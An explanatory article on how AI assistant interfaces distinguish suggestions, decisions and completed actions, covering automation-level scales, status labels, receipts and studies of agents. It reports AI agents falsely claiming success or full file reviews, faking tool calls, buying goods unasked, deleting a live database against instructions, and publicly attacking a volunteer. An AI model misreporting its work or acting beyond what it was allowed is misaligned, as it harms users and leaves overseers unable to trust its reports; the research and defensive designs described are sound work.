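# Suggestions, decisions and completed actions in AI assistant interfaces

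## Suggestions, decisions and actions

An AI assistant is a computer program, today usually a large language model with other software around it, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Early chatbots could only reply with text, but current assistants can also search the web, fill in forms, send email, spend money and change files. Because they give advice and report finished work in the same conversation, the user has to tell from a line of text or a button label whether the assistant is proposing an action, is about to take it, or has already taken it. Engineers who automated aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles faced an earlier form of this problem, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

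### The terms

Take a user who means to catch the 09:03 and asks an assistant, "Is there an earlier train to Leeds on Friday?"

A suggestion is an option, text or step that the assistant offers and that changes nothing until a person acts on it, such as "There is one at 07:33." A recommendation is a suggestion that singles out one option as the best, such as "Take the 07:33, it's direct." A decision is the choice of an option by whoever has the authority to choose. An action is a change outside the conversation, such as a sent message, a payment or a deleted file. Buying the ticket is an action, but looking up the timetable is not, because it leaves the user's bank account and seat reservation unchanged.

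An agent is an AI system that can carry out actions over several steps on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. It counts fetching information from a website as an action. The narrower sense of "action", which excludes such lookups, suits interfaces better because users seldom need to approve or reverse a lookup.

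In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers use and measure the term "agent" and found that it has no settled meaning. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses the language model's control over its own steps and tools. Neither definition specifies whether an agent must ask before it buys a train ticket. Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, which Shome and colleagues called "prompt gambling".

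Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Over-reliance is accepting machine advice that is wrong. The two often occur together, but a user who books the 07:33 train solely on the assistant's advice shows automation bias even if it is the best train, and over-relies only if it is a bad one. Older papers use "over-reliance" more broadly. Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general in 1997, used it to define misuse and said it could lead to monitoring failures as well as biased decisions. In their sense, a pilot who stops watching the instruments over-relies on the autopilot, even without having received any advice.

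### The ten-level scale

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, and for some time engineers used such lists to divide work between the two. Thomas Sheridan recalls in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the prevailing view in the 1970s treated a system as either automated or not. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. These fitted neither description, because an operator steered them from a distance while a computer handled part of the work. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels between full human control and full automation. Most people now cite the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases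 that version and applies it to the Leeds question.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the Leeds question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user reads the timetable alone |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | The assistant lists every Friday train before 09:03 |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three of them |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes the 07:33 |
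| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It proposes the 07:33 and books it if the user says yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It books the 07:33 unless the user objects within ten minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books the 07:33 and then reports the booking |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It books the train and mentions this only if the user asks |
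| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | It books the train, and the software determines whether the user hears of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It books the train, and nothing the user types makes a difference |

The decision to buy passes from the user to the assistant between levels 5 and 6. If the user reads the reply and does nothing more, levels 2 to 5 all leave them without a ticket. Level 2 gives them a long list of trains. Level 3 gives them a shorter list, because the assistant has dropped some trains for reasons the reply may or may not give. Level 4 gives them one proposal, and at level 5 the assistant has the purchase ready but needs the user's approval. At level 6, the assistant buys the ticket after ten minutes if the user hasn't responded. At level 7, it has already bought the ticket before the user reads the reply.

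So the decision passes from person to machine between levels 5 and 6. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), an introduction to the scale, draws the line at the same point. Up to level 5 the computer acts only when someone has explicitly told it to, and from level 6 it can act without being told. Inagaki's example of level 6 is the Airbus A350. When the cabin suddenly loses pressure, the aircraft's computer warns the pilots and starts a countdown of about ten seconds. If they neither cancel the warning nor take manual control, the aircraft moves sideways off its course to avoid traffic below and begins an emergency descent.

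The countdown makes sense in a cockpit, where two trained people are sitting in front of the display and may have lost consciousness. It works less well on a phone, where the software can't tell from a lack of response whether the user saw the notice. A user who reads the notice about the 07:33 and lets the ten minutes run out has arguably made a decision, but a user whose phone was in a bag has not.

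Inagaki and colleagues added a level 6.5 for emergencies that leave no time for a veto. At this level, the computer announces what it is doing and does it at once. A Japanese train-protection system works this way, sounding a warning and applying the emergency brake together when a train is about to run past a stop signal. At level 7, the computer acts first and tells the person afterward. Inagaki describes a car that brakes hard to avoid a collision and displays a message about it only after it has stopped. Inagaki says advance notice matters because it keeps people from losing track of what is going on. At level 6.5, the Leeds user would see "Booking the 07:33 now", which would explain the charge on the card even though the user could no longer stop the booking.

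The boundaries between the lower levels are less clear. In the 2000 wording, level 3 is a shortlist. Inagaki illustrates level 3 with a fault-finding aid that lists every possible cause of a breakdown and marks the most likely one, which is already a recommendation. An assistant that lists all the Friday trains and puts a "best choice" badge on one would therefore count as level 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether one considers the list or the badge.

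Fewer systems are designed to work at levels 8 to 10. Inagaki considers these levels unsuitable when people and computers share a goal, but notes that a poor interface can put a system there by accident. In an example from Inagaki's own experience, a computer stopped responding in the middle of an urgent email, with no message on the screen, and the missing text appeared about ten minutes later. The computer had been installing updates without asking or telling anyone, which Inagaki places at level 9. A booking agent designed for level 7 also moves to a higher level whenever its report fails to arrive. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which applied the scale to software that helps people explore data, found only five of the ten levels in use. The highest was the one at which the system acts and then informs the person.

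### Why the screens look alike

A list of trains or a countdown is easy to recognise, but levels 4, 5 and 7 can look the same. The natural design for each is a card showing one train, with "Friday, 07:33, Leeds", a price and a button. At level 4, the button opens the railway's website, where the user can choose whether to buy the ticket. At level 5, it buys the ticket. At level 7, it opens a ticket the user already owns. Headings such as "Your train on Friday" and "Sorted, the 07:33!" fit all three. The cards differ in the state of the booking system, which they show only if a designer has included it.

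Aircraft collision avoidance offers a close parallel. In Inagaki's example of level 4, the system orders the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot decides whether to obey and then flies the manoeuvre. Inagaki also imagines a version with an extra button that the pilot presses to have the system fly the manoeuvre. That version would be level 5, even though the order and the display would be the same.

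A user also cannot work out the level from how capable the assistant seems. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argue that developers choose it separately from capability. To show this, they describe five versions of one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, that differ only in the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The operator directs everything, while the observer can only watch and, if necessary, switch the agent off. An approver may specify in advance which actions need approval, and the agent does the rest without asking. This role is awkward for interfaces because the level can change within one task, and possibly on one screen. If only payments need approval, for example, the agent works at level 5 of the older scale when it pays and at level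 7 or above when it does anything else. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and traces the idea of graded levels back to Sheridan and Verplank.

### Four stages of a task

A single number for a whole system can't show how automation varies within it. The 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues that restated the scale also divided a task into four kinds of function: gathering information ("information acquisition"), analysing it ("information analysis"), choosing what to do ("decision and action selection") and doing it ("action implementation"). Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees.

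For the Leeds question, gathering means looking up timetables and fares. Analysing means working out which trains are direct, which tend to run late and which the user can reach from home in time. Choosing means settling on the 07:33, and carrying out means paying for it. An ordinary chatbot with web search automates gathering and analysing almost completely, then suggests a train and leaves the user to book it. A booking agent may automate all four stages.

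The ten levels mainly describe the last two stages. Inagaki gives the example of a night-vision display for cars that detects a pedestrian and draws a frame around them. The display helps the driver perceive and understand, but it counts as level 1 because it offers no advice about what to do.

An assistant can also shape a decision that it has no authority to make, because the user makes a real choice at the third stage from material that the assistant selected at the first and second. If the assistant searches one train company and misses another, the user at level 2 gets a supposedly complete list that omits the second company's trains. If it gives great weight to price, it may leave a comfortable direct train off the shortlist.

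### Does more automation mean less control?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that a single scale from human control to computer automation forces designers to give up some of one to get more of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) proposes two axes, so that a system can score high on both. With a modern camera, for example, the photographer picks the subject, the zoom and the moment, while software sets the focus and the aperture. Airbags and pacemakers call for much automation and little human control, since they have to act faster than anyone could approve. Piano playing calls for much human control and little automation, because people want to do it themselves. Shneiderman admits that his textbook had repeated the one-dimensional picture, and he quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the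 published levels more seriously than expected.

Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, also considers the timescale of control. A thermostat runs the heating from minute to minute without needing approval, while the householder sets the temperature for the day or the season. This gives the householder better control of the room's temperature than a manual valve would.

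The Leeds user could similarly leave a standing instruction that if a direct train leaves before nine on a Friday and costs under £40, the assistant should book it and tell the user. An assistant that follows this instruction works at level 7. An assistant at level 4 might propose the 07:33 without giving a reason or a way to see the other trains. The user who left the instruction does less of the work but has more say over the result. Shneiderman is therefore right that the scale fails to measure how much control a person has.

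The scale still describes who acts. Under the standing instruction, the user specified what sort of train would do, but the assistant chose the train and bought the ticket without anyone approving that particular purchase. A user who has forgotten the instruction needs to know this to avoid buying a second ticket. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a paper from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes the "who does what" perspective on automation, which includes the levels, from the "how to work together" perspective, which is closer to Shneiderman's concern. Sheridan makes a similar defence in his book, telling critics who found no design guidance in the scale that the 1978 report was never intended to give any.

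A more serious criticism of the four-stage model is that models of this kind may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. Jamieson and Skraaning accept this point in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, and agree with him that trust and teamwork also matter. For example, level 5 on the scale means that a person has to approve a proposal, but whether the person reads it first has to be tested in experiments.

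### Two ways to be mistaken

A user who sees the card for the 07:33 may misjudge whether the ticket has been booked. Someone who mistakes a suggestion (level 4) for a completed booking (level 7) will arrive at the station on Friday without a ticket. Someone who takes a completed booking for a suggestion has paid without knowing it, like the man whose agent bought eggs when he had only asked it to find some. The card can also be wrong, if it reports a booking that never went through.

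The user can also be wrong about who decided. At level 5, the assistant gathers the trains, ranks them and shows only one. When the user taps "yes", the log records a human decision, though the user may not have weighed anything. If the 07:33 turns out to involve two changes and a bus, the user will probably take the blame for choosing it.

Either mistake can occur without the other. A clear "Booked" label with a receipt corrects a user who thinks the ticket hasn't been bought, but the same user can understand the receipt and still wrongly believe that they chose the train.

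## Reports of actions that were never carried out

An assistant can reply "Your ticket to Leeds is booked" when the railway has no such booking. This is a false success, an agent's statement that a task is complete when the system's state shows it is not.

### Four replies and no ticket

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the 07:33 train and email a colleague, Sam, about it, and the assistant does neither. "I've booked the train and emailed Sam" is a false success. "The payment page rejected your card, so I couldn't book" is an honest failure, and the user still has time to buy a ticket. "I'll email Sam now" is a promise. It isn't false when the user reads it, but many assistants stop working once a reply ends, so Sam may never hear anything. A reply that consists only of "Hi Sam, I'm on the 07:33 on Friday" is a draft phrased as if the assistant had sent it. It doesn't claim that the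 email was sent, but a user who asked for one to be sent could mistake it for a copy of what Sam received.

Better wording or a clear label can deal with the promise and the draft. But if the software sets the label from the agent's own account, a false success will be labelled wrongly too, so a person or another program has to check the booking system.

### Checking the claim against the system

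Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of success in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted as agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark's software compared the final state of the company's database with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failed runs by the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both sets of phrases, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 sorted runs agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases.

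False success made up 45% of the failures for the airline, 47% for the shop and 3% for the telecom company. Most runs succeeded, so the share of all runs is much smaller, roughly one in ten for the airline and the shop. The method is a little coarse because Advani did not look up each claimed refund. The database check shows only that the task as a whole failed, and the phrases show only that the agent reported something as done. An agent that cancelled an order, truthfully reported the cancellation and got the refund wrong could therefore count as a false success. The method also misses any false statement in a run that ended in the right state.

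The telecom figure is the most interesting for interface design because the simulated customer in those tasks could also check the state of the system. If an agent wrote "all fixed" when it wasn't, the customer could see that. Advani treats the link between this ability and the figure as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only one of the three businesses that worked this way, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ in other ways.

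The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so the analysis didn't depend on phrases. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success" in the field. This figure excludes two agent designs that always wrote "success" and 3,120 runs that stopped without writing a status. The runs also used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current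 assistants falsely report success. In a typical false success, the agent made a series of requests that read data, made none that changed anything, and then reported that the task was complete.

### Half-finished work

A single pass-or-fail check suits a refund better than a long job, which an agent can leave half done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All five were feasible, and the files for each fitted into every model's working memory. In the prompts, the researchers asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. They then used software to search the record of each run for text from every file, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached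 the model.

In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent had not read all the files even by this lenient standard. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. A language model classified the replies using the list of unread files. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed full coverage. Grok-4.6 mostly did not mention the gap, which is arguably worse for the user, who then has no claim to check.

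A false claim to have read every file misleads users in the same way, because they believe that the review is finished, although reading a file is not an action in the sense used here. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and found that the assistant missed 58% of them in runs where it falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32% in runs where it had read something from every file. It missed even more, 77%, in runs where it reported a gap, but those users had a warning.

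The rates come from jobs that Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding. They used large, scattered collections of files because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

The figure is lower for everyday programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, against the record of the work before each report. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Their definition is broader than false success and includes miscounted files and untested explanations of a bug.

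Yang and colleagues also analysed a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action had occurred, or what it had changed, while 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the result to the project's main repository, but the request it was supposed to update drew on a contributor's separate copy. In another case, the agent reported the live service as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that reflected the previous version.

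In this set, agents rarely invented an action outright. Usually they did act, but achieved less than they reported. The set is biased because it includes only cases where the user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it. The developers also worked on public projects and had agreed to have their sessions logged, so they may not resemble programmers in a company.

### What the developers of the models report

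Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. If graders reward a convincing final message without checking the work, a model can earn the reward by appearing to have finished the task. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file-review test came after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete runs still ended in a misleading reply.

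Anthropic and OpenAI now discuss the problem in their system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and known faults. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it sends out, without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it observed in GPT-5.6 during coding work. In an experiment consistent with Anthropic's point about subagents, Smyth and colleagues required Claude models to use them. More runs then covered every file, but a larger share of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading reply.

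The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) cites the card for Claude Fable 5, which gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file-review test, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests used different tasks, so both numbers can be right, but the 4.6% rate would greatly underestimate false reports on a long audit.

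The evidence for later models is less direct. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows an operator's instructions to say things it knows to be false. However, models that falsely report success usually do so without being told to. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the count does not include a separate rate for false reports of completion.

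### Who notices

One safeguard is to have a second language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well five models, given several kinds of instruction, could tell false successes from real ones. The best score was 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving three of the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

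Advani also trained a much simpler program on labelled examples to recognise telltale words and word pairs, and it reached about 0.83. If staff could review only a tenth of all runs, this program would show them 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms, and it performed considerably worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

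Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model given only a one-line request to look for such claims found 60%. This suggests that checking claims one at a time against a record works better than making a general request. The detector also did better than Advani's judges, but those were older models with a different task, so the studies don't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

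Few people have such a detector, and most depend on noticing the problem themselves. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used these posts to build a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure in delegated work, then used a language model to find and label 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. Reports of actions that the agent never took accounted for 679 instances (10.3%), the fourth-largest category. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. Other categories cover agents that did more than the user wanted, which can lead to delegation regret.

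The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of tasks. People post about what annoys or surprises them, much of the material came from programmer communities, and the labelling software missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. False reports that nobody noticed can't appear in the data. Mittal and colleagues used Reddit only to identify kinds of failure, and ran a survey to learn how common they are. How often a failure came up on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many survey participants had experienced it.

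The survey had 73 participants, all experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 failures and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, so every failure received between 14 and 17 ratings. Failures rated as more serious also tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the categories. Participants rated reports of actions never taken as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are expectations, since Mittal and colleagues did not test whether participants could catch a false report in their own work. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who only found it plausible.

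Participants faced with misreporting mostly proposed checking the agent's work by hand. That takes time, and so does sorting out a false report once it is caught. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, users sent a median of three further messages to do this, and nine or more in one case in ten.

### Status labels

In a prose reply, often only the verb tense indicates the state of a task, as in "I'll book", "I'm booking" and "I've booked". An interface can show the state separately, in a fixed place and with a fixed set of labels. Six labels would cover the ordinary cases.

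| Label | State of the task | On the card for the Leeds train |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Nothing has changed, and nothing will unless the user takes up the option | "07:33, direct. Not booked" |
| Awaiting approval | The agent has the action ready and needs a yes or no | "Ready to pay. Book this train?" |
| Running | The action has started and there is no result yet | "Waiting for the railway to confirm" |
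| Done | The system acted on has confirmed the change | "Booked", with a link to the booking |
| Blocked | The action did not go through and can't continue without help | "Card rejected. No ticket booked" |
| Uncertain | The action may or may not have gone through | "The site stopped responding after payment. Check before trying again" |

Designers are most likely to leave out the last label, "uncertain". Without it, the interface has to show something else when the railway's website freezes just after the agent has sent the payment. The user may then buy a second ticket after seeing "blocked", or go to the station without a ticket after seeing "done".

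The labels help only if the software bases them on evidence other than the agent's closing message. The software should mark a booking "done" only after the railway confirms it. No outside system can confirm a file review, but the software can count the files the agent opened and show "31 of 40 files read" beside the summary. In the runs that Smyth and colleagues studied, such a count would have exposed most of the false claims that a review was complete.

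The full set of six is a design proposal, but people have tried interfaces that contain parts of it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps on a screen while a panel beside it marks each step of the plan as verified. One participant asked the agent to find and like a video of a particular game. When all six steps had passed, the banner "Verification passed, task completed" appeared next to the simulated app, which showed the liked video. Participants saw the label together with the plan and the app, so their experience reflects the whole interface more than the label's wording.

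Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people new to agents use two commercial products, Operator and Manus. Manus shows progress indicators and a detailed log of its actions, while Operator has a plainer chat window. Participants generally succeeded at the simple tasks they received, but Shome and colleagues concluded that the agents presumed trust without establishing credibility and produced an overwhelming amount of communication. A progress display gives users more to read, but doesn't by itself give them a reason to believe it.

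"Done" can refer to a single action or to the whole task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that some study participants using the web agent Magentic-UI changed the plan after the agent had produced its "Final Answer". When that happens, a label attached to the action ("Ticket booked") remains true, but one attached to the whole task ("Trip complete") may not.

### Receipts

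A receipt is a record of one action with a link to the thing that changed, such as the booking on the railway's own site or the message in the Sent folder. An ordinary user can use it to check the action, much like the telecom customers in Advani's runs, who could check the system themselves.

Confirmation that an action was carried out has to come from somewhere other than the model, because a log that an agent can write to is weak evidence of what it did. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are records of operations that the agents had not performed.

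*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the model can only request an operation, such as a search of the user's email, and a separate program, the runtime, performs it. The runtime creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of the input and output, and signs it with a secret key that the model doesn't have. If the model mentions an operation with no matching receipt, software can flag the claim as made up.

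This catches an invented email search, but the runtime records only what it sent and what came back. If the railway's site answered "request received" and later dropped the booking, the receipt would be genuine but the user would have no ticket. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request sign the receipt, so the railway itself would confirm the booking. In several other schemes, the receipt is signed by the agent or by a go-between that the agent's operator runs. The railway's signature is better evidence for the user, but it requires the railway to take part.

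Receipts also create a privacy problem, since a complete record of an assistant's actions reveals its user's life in detail. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that such logs can retain sensitive content, and calls for limits on who can read them, what they contain and how long they are kept.

A genuine receipt can still lead to a false conclusion. The agent that uploaded its changes to the wrong repository could have produced a valid receipt for the upload, signed by the site that hosts the code. The developer needed to see the actual destination next to the one they had asked for. Yang and colleagues propose that a report name the exact item it concerns, the record that supports the claim and anything that remains unchecked. They have not tested how this would affect readers. Mittal and colleagues similarly propose screenshots or short replays of what the agent did.

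*HANSEL* (2026) tested this kind of evidence with users, who could open and use the pages behind each answer when checking a web agent's work. The pages made checking more efficient, and an answer without any could immediately stand out as needing a closer look. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others confirmed only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether those steps were correct.

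## Actions taken when the user wanted advice

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Fowler wanted a suggestion, but a few minutes later his phone showed that Operator had bought the eggs through the grocery service Instacart. According to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the bill to about $31.

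Operator had started on another site, where a dozen eggs cost $5.99 but the minimum order was $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. Fowler had logged in to the grocery services so Operator could search them, and had then walked away from the computer. He had not thought about the credit cards saved on those services. Operator later reported the total as $19.68, which was also wrong.

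Operator treated a request to find eggs as a request to buy them, and skipped a confirmation that would probably have exposed the misunderstanding. OpenAI had designed it to ask before any purchase, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale, but here it acted at level 7. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The misread request and missing confirmation are enough to explain the purchase, although AARP, an American organisation for older people, later wrote that Operator "went rogue".

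Operator didn't always buy something when asked to "find" it. Fowler also asked it to log in to an internet provider's site and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan". Operator found one but did not switch plans, and when Fowler asked for the full price, it warned that the price would go up after an introductory period. Fowler was following along this time, so the difference could come from the wording, the website or the user's presence.

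### What the incident records contain

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify the egg purchase as an "unrequested action". They collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 failure modes by what went wrong between the person and the agent. One incident could fall under several modes. They also separated the 453 incidents in which the user took part in each step from the 242 in which the agent took the lead. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants.

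The largest mode is boundary violation, with 261 incidents in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. Many did not involve an action in the sense used here. For example, a student asked an image generator to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In one case that did involve actions, a coding agent looked up a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

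Another mode, limited visibility, covers 38 incidents in which users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The egg purchase arguably fits this mode too, since Fowler learned of it from a credit card app.

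These counts don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same period. The databases rely on public reports, which favour severe outcomes and consumer products. The case of a $31 grocery bill was probably included only because the customer was a newspaper columnist. Failures that nobody notices rarely appear at all, so the count of 38 for limited visibility is likely to be especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not picked out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 overall. The Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, some about agents that went beyond giving advice, don't give a rate either.

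Boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy. The high-autonomy cases come mostly from recent years and involve different products, so the similar shares don't establish that autonomy makes no difference. The records are more useful for showing how the consequences change with autonomy. When an image generator exceeds a request, the user can discard the picture, but an agent that exceeds one may already have spent money.

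Wang and colleagues argue that this depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. An agent that could only report would have answered Fowler's request with a list of eggs. Telling an agent not to act protects users less than removing its ability to act. The coding agent Replit deleted a company's live database even though the founder had repeatedly told it to make no changes.

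### Twenty students and an email

Incident records contain little about how users feel when an agent acts and the result is acceptable. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied this in *Assistant or Actor?* with 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with a similar range of actions. They worked on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account.

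Each student did five tasks in the same order and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one. The table gives the average ratings for four of the seven questions.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers and recommend one | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
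| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Identify the right file to submit and check that nothing is missing | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The students trusted OpenClaw most when it recommended an internship and least when it sent the email. They wanted to approve the email much more than any other task, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with three of the other tasks, but not significantly less than with the schedule. Their ratings did not differ significantly between tasks on how much supervision the agent needed, how well they understood what it would do, or how much they wanted to check the result.

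Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone did not make students want approval. Their main evidence is the submission check, which they designed as the task with the highest stakes but where students wanted approval least. They suggest that the email was different because it reached another person and nobody could take it back. But in the submission check, the agent only named a file, and the student would still have had to submit it. The email was the only one of the five tasks that asked for an action outside the student's own files. The study therefore can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of acting at all, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways.

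All 20 students commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One of them, P18, had told it to send the email once it was written, yet still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". P18 might have wanted to add or leave out some context. Fowler's complaint was different, because Fowler had never asked for a purchase. P18 had asked for the email to be sent but had not seen what it would say, and asking an assistant to send an email does not necessarily mean accepting any wording.

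Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which the user regrets that the agent acted without asking, even though the result was good. It also appeared in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder. P13 complained that OpenClaw had "failed to mention" the file.

The evidence for regret is less direct than the evidence that students wanted approval. Students did not rate their regret, so the researchers inferred it from written comments and ratings of success. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some students may have disliked the email itself as well as the lack of a preview.

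The sample was small and came from one university department. The tasks were always in the same order, so every student did the email task just after a harmless file search, and did the remaining tasks after seeing OpenClaw send a message without warning. The version of OpenClaw in the study did not show emails before sending them, so the students were partly reacting to that design. Pochampally and colleagues expect stronger reactions with real accounts and with less technical users, but they tested neither.

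### Do people keep risky actions for themselves?

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found little sign that people do irreversible actions themselves when they can, as they might if they wanted more control over them. They built a website for managing posts and user accounts, and gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks that involved creating, reading, updating or deleting records. One group had only the ordinary pages and buttons. Another could also use a chat assistant that could make the changes, and a third had the same assistant and was told to rely on it as much as possible.

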